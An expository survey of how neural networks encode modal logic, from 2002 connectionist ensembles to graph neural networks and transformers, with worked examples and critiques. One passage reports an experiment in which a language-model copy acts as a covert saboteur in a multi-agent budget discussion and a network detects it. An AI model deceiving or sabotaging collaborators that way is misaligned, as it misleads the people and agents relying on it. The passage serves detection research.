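Whether □p is true at one world depends on what is true at other worlds, so a network that handles □ and ◇ has to represent several worlds separately and pass information between them. In *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming* (2002), d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay gave each possible world its own small neural network and connected two networks whenever one world was accessible from the other. The approach takes its name from their later journal article, *Connectionist modal logic* (2007).

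### A network for one world

Each small network follows a design called C-IL2P, from Garcez and Zaverucha (1999), in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. C-IL2P turns a logic program, which is a list of facts and if-then rules, into a network with one hidden layer. Here is a program that d'Avila Garcez and colleagues use as an illustration:

- A if B and C and not D.
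- A if E and F.
- B.

The network has an input unit and an output unit for each letter, and a hidden unit for each rule. The hidden units compute "and", and the output units compute "or". An activation of 1 means true and −1 means false. The units use a smooth function, h(x) = 2/(1 + e⁻ˣ) − 1, where x is the total input minus the threshold, so most activations fall between −1 and 1. The builder picks a cut-off, say 0.6, and counts a letter as true above 0.6 and false below −0.6.

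The weights must be large enough to keep every unit's activation out of the gap between −0.6 and 0.6. For this program the algorithm's formulas give a minimum weight of 6.93, so 7 is enough. The hidden unit for the first rule gets weights of 7 from B and C, −7 from D, and a threshold of 11.2. If all three conditions hold as weakly as they can, each contributes 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The total of 12.6 exceeds the threshold by 1.4, so the activation is h(1.4) = 0.604, just above the cut-off. If one condition narrowly fails while the other two hold fully, the total is 7 + 7 − 4.2 = 9.8, which is 1.4 below the threshold, and the activation is −0.604.

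Each output unit feeds back to the input unit for the same letter, and the network runs until nothing changes. Suppose we add C to the program as a second fact and start with every unit off. B and C turn on in the first pass, because the hidden units for facts need no input. A turns on in the second pass, because B and C are now on and D is still off. The network treats "not D" as true whenever D can't be derived from the program, a convention called default negation.

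The result, with A, B and C true, is a fixpoint of the program, so applying the rules again changes nothing. Because h is smooth, backpropagation can then adjust the weights from examples, with the rules as a starting point.

### Connecting the worlds

A modal program has a list of rules for each world and a list of which worlds are accessible from which. The conditions and conclusions of the rules can include □ and ◇. Within one world's network, C-IL2P treats □q as an ordinary letter with its own units, so nothing yet connects it with q.

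The *Modalities Algorithm* of d'Avila Garcez and colleagues makes that connection by adding hidden units between the networks. These units carry out four rules of natural deduction, a style of proof with rules for introducing and eliminating each operator.

| Rule | Inference | Added units |
|---|---|---|
| □ elimination | From □A at a world to A at every world it sees | One in each accessible world's network |
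| □ introduction | From A at every accessible world to □A | An "every world" unit |
| ◇ introduction | From A at an accessible world to ◇A | A "some world" unit |
| ◇ elimination | From ◇A to A at one accessible world | One in a network that the builder picks |

Suppose a world has access to two others and the cut-off is 0.6. Its "every world" unit for A adds up A's activations in the other two networks. The total is at least 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 if A is true at both worlds and at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if A is false at one, so the unit needs a threshold between 0.4 and 1.2. The "some world" unit's total is at least 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 if A is true at one of the worlds and at most −1.2 if A is false at both, so its threshold must be between −1.2 and −0.4.

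With n accessible worlds and a cut-off of 0.6, the "every world" threshold must lie between n − 1.6 and 0.6n. At n = 4 both limits are 2.4, so no threshold works. For n worlds the cut-off must exceed (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.82 for ten worlds and 0.98 for a hundred. One false world among a hundred changes the total only slightly, so the values for the other 99 must be very close to 1.

The 2002 paper defines n as the number of worlds in the whole ensemble, but the formulas are reliable only if n is the number of worlds that the given world sees. If a world sees two of the three worlds in an ensemble, the paper's definition puts the "some world" threshold between −1.8 and −1.4. With a threshold of −1.6, two activations of −0.7 would add up to −1.4, which is above the threshold, and ◇A would turn on even though A is false at both worlds.

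### An example with three worlds

The 2002 paper's main example has three worlds, with worlds 2 and 3 accessible from world 1. World 1 has the rules "□q if r" and "r if ◇s", world 2 has the fact s, and world 3 has the rule "◇p if q".

The table shows the order in which the units turn on, starting from s. The activations are for a cut-off of 0.6, weights of 2.5 within each world, weights of 4 from the added units, and thresholds of 0.8 for "every world" and −0.8 for "some world".

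| Step | Statement | World | Reason | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 2 | It is a fact | 0.74 |
| 2 | ◇s | 1 | World 1 sees world 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | r | 1 | r if ◇s | 0.73 |
| 4 | □q | 1 | □q if r | 0.72 |
| 5 | q | 2 and 3 | □ elimination | 0.76 |
| 6 | ◇p | 3 | ◇p if q | 0.73 |

At step 2, s has an activation of 0.74 (on) at world 2 and −0.76 (off) at world 3. The sum, −0.02, is above the "some world" unit's threshold of −0.8, so the unit turns on. After step 5, q has an activation of 0.76 at both worlds, and the sum, 1.52, turns on the "every world" unit. This raises the activation of □q at world 1 from 0.72 to 0.99.

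D'Avila Garcez and colleagues give the result for world 3 as q and ◇s. The ◇s is surely a misprint for ◇p, since world 3 has no rule for ◇s and has no access to a world where s could be true.

### What does the theorem guarantee?

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that for every program of this kind there is an ensemble that computes the program's modal operator. The operator takes the statements that are true so far at each world and returns the ones that follow in one step. A corollary covers ensembles whose outputs feed back to their inputs. If the program is "acceptable", which roughly means that its rules don't go round in circles, the ensemble settles into the operator's only fixpoint from any starting point.

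The theorem shows that networks can encode modal inferences. But the example includes a conclusion it can't support, because the ensemble derives ◇p at world 3, which sees no worlds. In Kripke semantics, ◇p is always false at such a world. The facts, rules and accessibility list therefore can't all be right, and the ensemble doesn't flag the conflict. One repair is to assume that the list is incomplete and that world 3 also sees itself. ◇ elimination then activates p there, which makes ◇p true.

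The ensemble also gets □ wrong at worlds with no accessible worlds. Every □ statement is trivially true at such a world, but the algorithm adds "every world" units only where there are accessible worlds, so □p stays off unless a rule turns it on. Requiring every world to have at least one accessible world, a frame condition called seriality, would remove both problems.

The corollary's claim about starting points is also too strong. In the example, □q at world 1 turns on q at worlds 2 and 3, and when q is on at both worlds it turns on □q. Suppose we delete the fact s, so that nothing should be true at any world, and start the ensemble with r on. In the first pass r turns on □q, which turns on q at the other two worlds. Then r goes off, because ◇s is off, but □q and q keep each other on forever. If the ensemble instead starts with everything off, everything stays off.

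The problem arises because the ensemble's wiring does not match the operator in the theorem. The ensemble contains this circle but the operator does not, because the operator's printed definition includes the two introduction rules and omits □ elimination. For programs without "not", starting with every unit off avoids the problem.

### Which world makes "possibly" true?

If ◇s is true at world 1, then s is true at some world accessible from world 1, but ◇s does not specify which one. An ordinary proof introduces a name for a new world and assumes nothing about it except that s is true there. The ensemble has no spare worlds, so its builder chooses one of the accessible worlds in advance, and ◇s activates s in that world's network.

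In the example, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues pick world 2, where s is already a fact. If they had picked world 3, the ensemble would have computed s as true there, which doesn't follow from the program. Any rule at world 3 with s as a condition would then have produced further unsupported conclusions. They acknowledge that different choices can lead to different fixpoints. They compare this to Gabbay's method for reasoning about time, which picks a future moment and backtracks if the choice turns out badly, but the ensemble has no procedure for backtracking.

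Because the set of worlds is fixed, an ensemble also computes only what follows from a program in one arrangement of worlds, which is closer to model checking than to testing validity. The 2002 paper leaves logics with frame conditions, such as S4 and S5, for future work, although a builder who wants a transitive relation can list the extra pairs of worlds by hand.

The rules can't contain nested operators such as □□q either, but this limit is easier to work around. If every world's network has the rule "t if □q", where t is a new letter, then □t can stand in for □□q. Each further level of nesting needs another new letter and another rule in every network.

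### Learned rules and fixed wiring

The 2002 paper reports no learning experiments, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues argue that learning should be easy because each world's network is an ordinary one that backpropagation can train. However, the connections between networks are fixed and pass through units with a step function, which has no useful gradient for backpropagation. An ensemble could therefore learn a new rule for world 1 from examples, but not the meaning of □ or that world 2 is accessible from world 1.

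An advantage of fixing the meaning of □ is that □q at world 1 will still depend on q at worlds 2 and 3, no matter how training changes the rules within a world. A network that had to learn this from examples might learn it for q but not for p.

But the ensemble doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. The unit for □q has no part that stands for q, just as their "A&B" node had no part that stood for A. The ensemble needs separate connections for □q, □p and □r, and a builder could leave out those for □p without affecting the rest. The Modalities Algorithm does treat all letters alike, but it is an ordinary program that manipulates symbols and runs before the network exists.

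The computer scientist John McCarthy had criticised neural networks for "propositional fixation", the inability to go beyond whole statements to relations between things. *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* counters that connectionist modal logic lets networks encode relational knowledge as accessibility relations. This is true, but the relation exists only in how the networks are wired together. Reasoning about a different relation requires building a different ensemble, whereas a person can read that world 3 now sees world 1 and carry on reasoning.

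### Wise men and muddy children

The accessibility relation can also represent what an agent knows. If the agent can't tell two situations apart, each is accessible from the other, and □p means that the agent knows p. In *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb added time to the ensembles and applied them to the muddy children puzzle, a puzzle about knowledge in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own.

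d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning* (2005), extended the method to intuitionistic logic, which accepts a statement only when there is a way to prove it. In Kripke models for this logic, accessibility is reflexive and transitive, and we can think of it as leading from one state of knowledge to later ones. "A implies B" is true at a world if B is true at every accessible world where A is true. "Not A" is true at a world if A is true at none of the worlds it sees.

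The ensemble handles implication by copying each rule into the networks of all accessible worlds. Negation uses the "every world" unit with weights of −1. With three accessible worlds and a cut-off of 0.6, the unit's total input is at least 1.8 if A is false at all of them and at most 1.4 if A is true at at least one, so a threshold of 1.6 separates the two cases.

They illustrate the method with a puzzle about three wise men. A king has three red hats and two white ones, and puts a hat on each man's head. Each man can see the others' hats but not his own, and the king asks them in rounds whether they know the colour of their own hats. In the modelled case, men 1 and 3 have red hats and man 2 has a white one.

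The model has nine networks, one for each man at each of three moments. In the first round, man 1's network has the rule that his hat is red if he knows that both other hats are white. He sees a red hat on man 3, so the rule doesn't apply. In the second round, the rule is that his hat is red if he knows that either of the others is white. He knows that man 2's hat is white, so the unit for "man 1 knows that his own hat is red" turns on.

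This is the right answer, but the designers did the hardest step of the puzzle themselves. A wise man has to infer from the silence in the first round that there is at most one white hat, because someone would have spoken up if there were two. The ensemble doesn't make this inference, because its designers wrote the conclusion into the second-round rule. They also left learning experiments with the intuitionistic model for later, and said that training should not change the units for negation.

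### Learning which worlds count

A more recent system learns the accessibility relation. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, replace the list of which worlds are accessible from which with a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1. They say that connectionist modal logic also trained its networks end to end, but kept the accessibility relation hidden in the networks' internal states. This description doesn't fit the 2002 paper, where the person building the network supplies the relation. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, correctly describes the older system as taking the relation as given.

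In the new system, truth also comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If A(w, v) is the degree to which world w sees world v, and φ(v) is the degree to which φ is true at v, then

- □φ at w is the minimum, over all worlds v, of 1 − A(w, v) + φ(v);
- ◇φ at w is the maximum, over all worlds v, of A(w, v) + φ(v) − 1.

If every number is 0 or 1, these formulas give the ordinary truth conditions, provided that we replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A world that w doesn't see contributes at least 1 to the minimum and at most 0 to the maximum, so it has no effect.

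Sulc's example is a car at a red light. Next, the car could still be waiting, drive off on green, or drive through on red. Accessibility here means permission, and these situations are currently accessible to degrees 1, 0.9 and 0.6. The rule φ, "if the light is red, the car isn't moving", is true in the first two situations and false in the third.

| | Waiting | Driving on green | Driving on red |
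|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| φ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Term for □φ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Term for ◇(the car moves) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The rule □φ is therefore true to degree 0.4, and "the car may move" to degree 0.9. Training treats the 0.6 shortfall in □φ as an error and reduces it by lowering the accessibility of driving on red. When that accessibility reaches 0, the rule is fully true, and the car may still move on green. Someone had to write the rule, but no example had to label driving on red as forbidden.

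A plain minimum depends only on its smallest term, so it provides no information about the others during training. Sulc and Naddour therefore use a soft minimum, −τ log Σ exp(−x/τ), which every term influences. Here the x's are the terms and τ is a small number, usually 0.1. In the traffic example, the soft minimum is still 0.400 to three decimal places, and the corresponding soft maximum is 0.905 instead of 0.9.

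The soft minimum is never higher than the true one, but it can be much lower. When all n terms are equal, it is too low by τ times the natural logarithm of n. Suppose φ is fully true at 1,000 fully accessible worlds, so □φ should be 1. With τ at 0.1, the soft minimum is 0.31. Sulc and Naddour also compute an upper estimate, a weighted average of the terms, which is 1 here. The network therefore outputs the interval from 0.31 to 1, which contains the right value but covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

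Intervals can also be used to detect contradictions. A statement's lower bound measures how strongly the evidence supports it, and its upper bound is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose a speaker firmly defends a budget in one round of a discussion and rejects it in another, giving evidence of 0.9 for "this speaker thinks the budget is fair" and 0.8 against. The lower bound is 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.2, so the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by 0.7. Sulc and Naddour add up these excesses across all worlds and formulas to get a contradiction loss. Training can reduce it by changing what is true at the worlds, the accessibility matrix, or both.

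### Frame conditions after training

The 2002 ensemble has exactly the accessibility relation that its builder lists, while a learned relation has whatever properties training gives it. Sulc and Naddour provide a penalty for each of five frame conditions, including reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity. Each penalty is zero only when the relation meets that condition. Sulc and Naddour don't use these penalties in any of their experiments, but instead measure how well the relation meets each condition after training.

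The conditions also can't hold exactly if the matrix comes from a sigmoid, whose values are always strictly between 0 and 1. If a world is accessible from itself only to degree 0.9, and p is false there, the term for that world in the minimum is 1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.1. □p can then be true to degree 0.1 at a world where p is completely false, so the inference from □p to p no longer holds exactly.

High scores on the conditions can mislead too. In one experiment the worlds were moments in the lives of simulated jet engines, and the learned relation scored 0.896 for reflexivity, 1.000 for symmetry and 0.998 for transitivity. Randomly shuffled relations of the same shape scored about as well. Sulc and Naddour explain that the formula for the matrix makes it symmetric, and that so few pairs of moments are related that the test of transitivity hardly ever applies.

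The computation is also less certain. Each soft operator provably gives an interval containing the correct minimum or maximum. For formulas without modal operators, inference provably finishes in a finite number of steps if the graph linking the formulas has no loops, but the proof gives no finite limit for graphs with loops. Most importantly, a trained network may still violate its axioms, because the loss only discourages contradictions. In the 2002 ensemble, by contrast, once □q is true at world 1, the wiring makes q true at every world accessible from it.

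### Do the modal operators improve results?

Graph colouring is a fairly clean test, in which each node of a network diagram must get one of three colours so that no two connected nodes match. If each node is a world and its neighbours are the worlds accessible from it, the rule for red is that "red" implies "not ◇red". Suppose a node is red to degree 0.8 and its reddest neighbour to degree 0.7. Then "not ◇red" is true only to degree 0.3 and the implication to degree 0.5, and training adjusts the colours to raise that degree.

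Sulc and Naddour tried this on 30 graphs of 12 to 30 nodes that all had a valid colouring.

| Method | Graphs solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Modal logic neural network | 29 |
| Graph neural network | 29 |
| Semantic loss, a non-modal way of training on logical constraints | 26 |
| The same training with a simple penalty in place of □ and ◇ | 18 |

The gap between 29 and 18 is too large to put down to chance (p = 0.001), so the modal operators did help that training method. But a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors, did equally well. Exact solvers, which are ordinary programs, colour all of these graphs. On 30 graphs, the difference between the modal network and the semantic loss method is not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

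In a second experiment, Sulc and Naddour hid a 16-node graph and showed the network only 60 valid colourings of it. Training made each accessibility value as large as the colouring rule allowed, so the values fell towards 0 for any two nodes that shared a colour in some colouring and rose towards 1 for the rest. The network recovered all 11 connections in the hidden graph and added no false ones. This is good evidence that a network can learn a correct accessibility relation and not just a useful one. It was an easy case, though, because a program that listed the pairs of nodes that never shared a colour would have found the same 11 connections.

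Relations with a direction are harder to learn. In another test, the worlds were the five sentences of a short story in scrambled order, and accessibility meant "can come next". There are 120 possible orders, so guessing finds the right one 0.8% of the time. The network found it for 23.5% of new stories, and for 32.7% when it started from better sentence vectors. A simpler network that used the better vectors to score pairs of sentences got 21.3% of stories right, and a language model with 7 billion parameters got 33.0%. When Sulc and Naddour forced the relation to be symmetric, the share of sentence pairs that the network put in the right order fell from 76.5% to 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the network's accuracy therefore depended on the direction of the learned relation.

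Modal logic contributed little to their most striking comparison. Six copies of a language model, one of them a saboteur, discussed a budget over twelve rounds. In the subtlest version, the saboteur changed its position politely while an honest participant sounded aggressive. The modal network identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs, and a language model reading the same transcript identified it in only 3. But the modal network got its evidence from a separate classifier, which scored whether each remark supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair. That classifier alone identified the saboteur in 13 runs. The modal part added a readable matrix of how much each participant should trust the others, but it did not improve accuracy.

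Sulc presents the case studies in the 2026 tutorial as illustrations, not benchmarks, and notes that an established, simpler method does as well or better on most of them. In one study that bears directly on systematicity, a network reads stories in which people come and go while someone moves a ball, and learns who witnessed each event. Each training question is about only one person's beliefs, such as where Anne thinks the ball is. The network can then work out where Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is by applying □ twice, once with Anne's accessibility relation and once with Bob's.

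No ensemble from 2002 could do that without extra letters and rules. The ability comes from how the software represents and processes formulas, not from training. The software stores each formula as a graph whose nodes are its subformulas, and computes □ the same way whatever formula comes after it. Nested formulas work because the computation follows the formula's parts, which is how Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system.

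## Exactly which modal formulas can standard neural architectures compute?

Sulc and Naddour, like d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, designed their networks for modal logic. Graph neural networks also compute modal formulas, although engineers designed them for other jobs, such as recommending products and predicting whether a molecule is toxic. Logicians have proved exactly which modal formulas these networks can compute.

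The input to a graph neural network is a set of nodes joined by edges, with a vector at each node. In every layer, the network computes a new vector for each node by combining the node's current vector with an aggregate of its neighbours' vectors, such as their sum. All nodes use the same weights, so the network works on graphs of any size. After the last layer, a threshold on each node's vector gives a yes or no for that node.

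*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) explains that a Kripke model is such a graph. Each world is a node with an arrow to every world accessible from it, and its vector lists which basic statements are true there. A world where p is true and q is false starts with the vector (1, 0). In connectionist modal logic, the builder wired the accessibility relation into the network. A graph neural network receives the relation as part of its input, so one network can evaluate its formula in any model.

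### One number for each part of a formula

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that for every formula of graded modal logic, there is a graph neural network that computes it. Graded modal logic extends □ and ◇ with operators that mean "at least k accessible worlds satisfy this". The network gives each world one entry for every part of the formula, which should end up as 1 if that part is true at the world and 0 if it is false. Each layer recomputes all the entries by the rules below and then clips them, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

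| Part of the formula | New entry, before clipping |
|---|---|
| A basic statement p | The old entry for p |
| ¬φ | 1 − φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ + ψ − 1 |
| ◇φ | The sum of φ over all accessible worlds |
| At least k accessible worlds satisfy φ | The same sum, minus (k − 1) |

Every rule is a weighted sum plus a constant, which a layer can compute. "Or" and □ need no separate rules, because "not", "and" and ◇ can express them.

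For example, □(p → q) is true at a world if q is true at every accessible world where p is true. The equivalent formula ¬◇(p ∧ ¬q) is true if no accessible world has p true and q false. It has six subformulas: p, q, ¬q, p ∧ ¬q, ◇(p ∧ ¬q), and the whole formula. Suppose worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, and no worlds are accessible from 2 or 3. Both p and q are true at world 2, only p is true at world 3, and neither is true at world 1. The table shows the entries that determine whether the formula is true at world 1.

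| After layer | ¬q at world 3 | p ∧ ¬q at world 3 | ◇(p ∧ ¬q) at world 1 | ¬◇(p ∧ ¬q) at world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 is correct, since world 3 has p without q. The last column is wrong for three layers because each entry is reliable only after the entries it depends on have reached their final values. One layer per part is always enough. This example has six parts, but nothing changes after the fourth layer.

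If q becomes true at world 3, that world's entry for ¬q is 1 − 1 = 0, so its entry for p ∧ ¬q is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The sum at world 1 is then 0, and the final entry is 1 − 0 = 1. The formula is now true at world 1, with the same weights as before.

The network also computes the correct values at worlds 2 and 3 in both runs. No worlds are accessible from them, so every □ statement is trivially true there. A sum over no worlds is 0, so the ◇ entry is 0 and the final entry is 1. The 2002 ensemble got such worlds wrong. It also needed extra letters and rules to handle nested operators, which are further entries here.

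Having many accessible worlds causes no errors as long as the entries are exactly 0 or 1, because clipping reduces any sum above 1 to 1. Slightly inaccurate entries could cause errors. If 100 accessible worlds each had an entry of 0.01 for φ instead of 0, the sum would be 1 and the network would treat ◇φ as true. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, by Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, uses the same construction but replaces the sum with the largest value, which here would be 0.01. For "at least k", it adds up the k largest values. The paper makes this change because it gives a cleaner answer to the question of what else such networks can compute, not to guard against inaccurate entries.

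### What a local network cannot compute

A network is local if each node receives information only from its neighbours. If it has L layers, a node's answer depends only on nodes at most L steps away. Barceló and colleagues use this to show that no local network can decide whether a node is red and some node in the graph is green. Suppose a chain has L + 2 red nodes and the last one is recoloured green. The correct answer for the first node changes from no to yes, but the network's answer stays the same.

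The property in that example is first-order, which means a formula can express it using "every", "some", the basic statements, the relation between nodes, and words like "not" and "and". Barceló and colleagues proved that a local network can compute a first-order property of nodes only if graded modal logic can express it, whatever functions the network uses to aggregate and combine vectors.

The restriction to first-order properties is necessary. Schwarzentruber gives the example of a node with more red successors than blue ones. Because sums have no upper limit, a single layer can count the successors of each colour and subtract one total from the other, but no first-order formula expresses this comparison for every possible number of successors.

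Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore studied networks whose aggregation counts at most k neighbours with the same vector, for some number k. These networks compute exactly the properties that graded modal logic expresses, and this result isn't restricted to first-order properties. If k is 1, only the presence or absence of each vector matters, as when the network takes the largest value, and the networks compute exactly the properties that basic modal logic expresses.

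The proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, with one pebble on a world in each of two models. The two worlds must agree on all basic statements. In each round, Spoiler moves either pebble to an accessible world, and Duplicator must move the other to an accessible world that agrees with the one Spoiler chose. She loses if there isn't one.

If Duplicator can survive as many rounds as a network has layers, and the network's aggregation ignores how often a vector occurs, then the network gives both starting worlds the same answer. Before the first layer, the starting worlds have the same vector because they agree on the basic statements. At each layer, every world that Spoiler can move to has a counterpart from which Duplicator can survive the remaining rounds. By the same reasoning one layer earlier, that world and its counterpart have the same vector. Both starting worlds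 therefore receive the same set of vectors, and the layer computes the same result for both.

The other half of the proof turns the game into formulas. For any world and any number of rounds, there is a modal formula that is true at exactly those worlds where Duplicator would survive. With finitely many basic statements, there are only finitely many different formulas for a fixed number of rounds. The formulas for all the worlds the network accepts can therefore be joined with "or" into a single formula that matches the network everywhere.

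In the game for graded modal logic, Spoiler picks a set of up to k accessible worlds and Duplicator picks equally many on her side. Spoiler then moves to a world in Duplicator's set, and she moves to one in his. If one world sees one p-world and another sees two, Duplicator can always answer in the basic game, but in the graded game Spoiler can pick the two p-worlds and Duplicator can't find two p-worlds to match them.

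Suppose a world sees three red worlds, five green ones and no others. The formula "exactly three red and exactly five green" doesn't fully describe this, because it is also true at a world that sees a blue one too. It needs the extra clause □(red or green). Cuenca Grau and colleagues found that a clause like this was missing from the formulas that the logician Martin Otto had published for the graded game, and they added it.

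The theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but the formula may be far too long to read. With two basic statements, four different vectors are possible before the first layer. For networks that ignore repetition, Cuenca Grau and colleagues give an upper bound of 64 vectors after one layer and about 10²¹ after two. They leave tight limits on formula length, and the extraction of formulas from real networks, for later work.

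The game also shows that a local network can't check frame conditions. Take a world that sees only itself, and a pair of worlds that see only each other, with p true at all three. Duplicator can keep matching moves forever, so a local network gives the same answer at all three worlds, although only the first model is reflexive. To get answers for the logic T, the user has to supply reflexive models.

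### Do arrows matter?

Barceló et al. and Cuenca Grau et al. state their theorems for undirected graphs in which no node is its own neighbour. In modal terms, accessibility is symmetric and no world is accessible from itself. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that this is an unusual choice for modal logic.

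Making accessibility symmetric can change which formulas are true. In the example above, it would make world 1 accessible from worlds 2 and 3. The formula ◇◇¬p would then be true at world 1, because p is false there and two steps lead to world 2 and back. With one-way arrows the formula is false, because the path stops at world 2. Symmetry also makes the inference from p to □◇p valid, because every step can be reversed.

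The assumption isn't essential, though, since the same weights work if each node collects vectors only from the nodes its arrows point to. Barceló and colleagues note that the theorem by Otto that their proof depends on works for both kinds of graph, and Schwarzentruber's lecture notes state the match for directed graphs, where a node may also point to itself. Such graphs include all models of T, S4 and S5 with finitely many worlds.

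### Adding up the whole room

The modal translation of a categorical sentence treats each thing as a world with an arrow to every world, including itself. A local network could evaluate it, but the graph for a room of 100 people would need 10,000 arrows. A global readout avoids this by giving every node, in each layer, the sum of the vectors of all the nodes in the graph, as well as its neighbours' vectors.

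This gives the network an operator for "some thing in the graph is φ". The rule is the same as for ◇φ, except that the sum is over all nodes. Adding "not" lets the network express all four categorical sentences. The table shows them for the earlier room, where Ann is an artist and a chemist, and Bob is a baker and a chemist.

| Sentence | Entry to add up | Ann | Bob | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
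| All chemists are artists | Chemist ∧ ¬artist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0, false |
| No chemists are artists | Chemist ∧ artist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0, false |
| Some chemists are artists | Chemist ∧ artist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, true |
| Some chemists are not artists | Chemist ∧ ¬artist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, true |

Cuenca Grau and colleagues also proved exact matches for networks with a readout. If both the aggregation and the readout ignore repetition, the networks compute exactly the formulas of basic modal logic plus the operator "somewhere in the graph". If both count up to a limit, the matching logic can also express "at least k things in the graph are φ". These logics can mix the two kinds of operator, as in "everyone in the room knows an artist".

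A related design, the graph transformer, ignores the edges and lets every node use information from every other node. Schwarzentruber reports a 2026 theorem by Veeti Ahvonen and colleagues that the first-order properties these networks can compute are exactly those expressible with basic statements, "and", "or", "not" and "some thing is φ". These expressions make up the language of the four categorical sentences.

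Readouts with unlimited sums can do more. Barceló and colleagues showed that they capture every formula of first-order logic that uses only two variables and may include the quantifier "at least k". For example, they can detect whether a node is red and some other node, not connected to it, has at least two blue neighbours. The network marks every node that has two blue neighbours, counts the marked nodes in the whole graph, and compares that total with the number of marked neighbours. If the total is larger, some marked node is not a neighbour. The comparison fails if counting stops at a limit. With a limit of 5, a node with 100 neighbours looks the same whether three or thirty other nodes are unconnected to it.

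### Recent extensions

Barceló and colleagues asked whether two-variable logic with counting can express every first-order property that a readout network can compute. S. P. Hauke and Przemysław Wałęga proved that it can't, using specially designed aggregation functions. Funk and Kojelis, in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout (Extended Summary)*, then showed that this also holds for networks that aggregate with ordinary sums.

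Their example is a frame condition, the strict linear order. No world sees itself, one of any two worlds sees the other, and accessibility is transitive, like "earlier than" among moments in time. Two-variable counting logic can't express this condition, but Funk and Kojelis proved that a directed graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 paths of two arrows. For three worlds, that means three arrows and one path. If w1 sees w2 and w3, and w2 sees w3, the only path goes from w1 through w2 to w3. Reversing the arrow from w1 to w3 makes a cycle, which still has three arrows but has three paths.

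A readout network can compute all of these numbers. Each node counts its successors, then adds up its successors' counts to get the number of two-arrow paths that start from it. The readout then sums these totals over the whole graph. The extra power comes from combining unlimited local sums with unlimited global ones. If the number of neighbours per node is bounded, as it is for atoms in molecules, the first-order properties that readout networks can compute are again exactly those of graded modal logic with global counting.

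Another extension, the recurrent graph neural network, removes the limit on distance by repeating a layer until it meets a stopping condition. No network with a fixed number of layers can decide whether a p-world is reachable in any number of steps, because the path may be longer than the network is deep. A recurrent network can start with an entry that is 1 where p is true, replace it at each step with ◇ of itself, and stop with a yes if the entry becomes 1. This evaluates the infinite formula "p or ◇p or ◇◇p or ...". Common knowledge of p has a similar form, since it means that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. It therefore requires p to be true at every world reachable in any number of steps.

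Schwarzentruber reports that Ahvonen and colleagues matched recurrent networks with logics in 2024. Networks that use floating-point numbers, as computers do, correspond to a logic of repeated rules like the one just described, with counting. Networks that use exact real numbers correspond to graded modal logic with infinitely long formulas.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau started from a network's behavior rather than its design. They showed that if adding worlds, arrows or true statements to a model never changes a network's answer from yes to no, the network is equivalent to a formula built from basic statements using only "and", "or" and "at least k accessible worlds". It is also equivalent to a network with no negative weights. This explains why the weights of −1 are needed. Adding an arrow to a world where p is false can make □p false, so a network that uses sums and has no negative weights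 can compute possibility but not necessity.

### Transformers and the logic of earlier positions

Language models are transformers, which take a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input rather than a graph, but a string can also be a Kripke model. Each position is a world with access to the earlier positions, and the basic statements specify which token is at each position. A transformer's attention step resembles evaluating ◇, because each position scores other positions and takes in information from those with high scores.

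In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) studied idealised transformers with hard attention and strict masking. With hard attention, each position takes in information only from the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost. With strict masking, a position can attend only to positions on one side of it, and not to itself. They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings that linear temporal logic can define.

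Linear temporal logic is a modal logic of positions in a sequence. Its main operator for looking back is "since". "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. "◇φ" is the special case "true since φ". One attention step can compute "φ since ψ" by attending to the latest earlier position where φ is false or ψ is true, and checking whether ψ is true there. Suppose φ is "the token is b" and ψ is "the token is #". At the end of "# b b c", the latest earlier token that isn't b is #, so "φ since ψ" is true. At the end of "# a b c", that token is a, so "φ since ψ" is false.

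These transformers can recognise strings that repeat "ab" any number of times. They can't recognise strings that consist of an even number of a's, because linear temporal logic can't express that a number is even. For every number of layers, there is a set of strings that they can only recognise with one more layer, just as some modal formulas can't be rewritten with less nesting.

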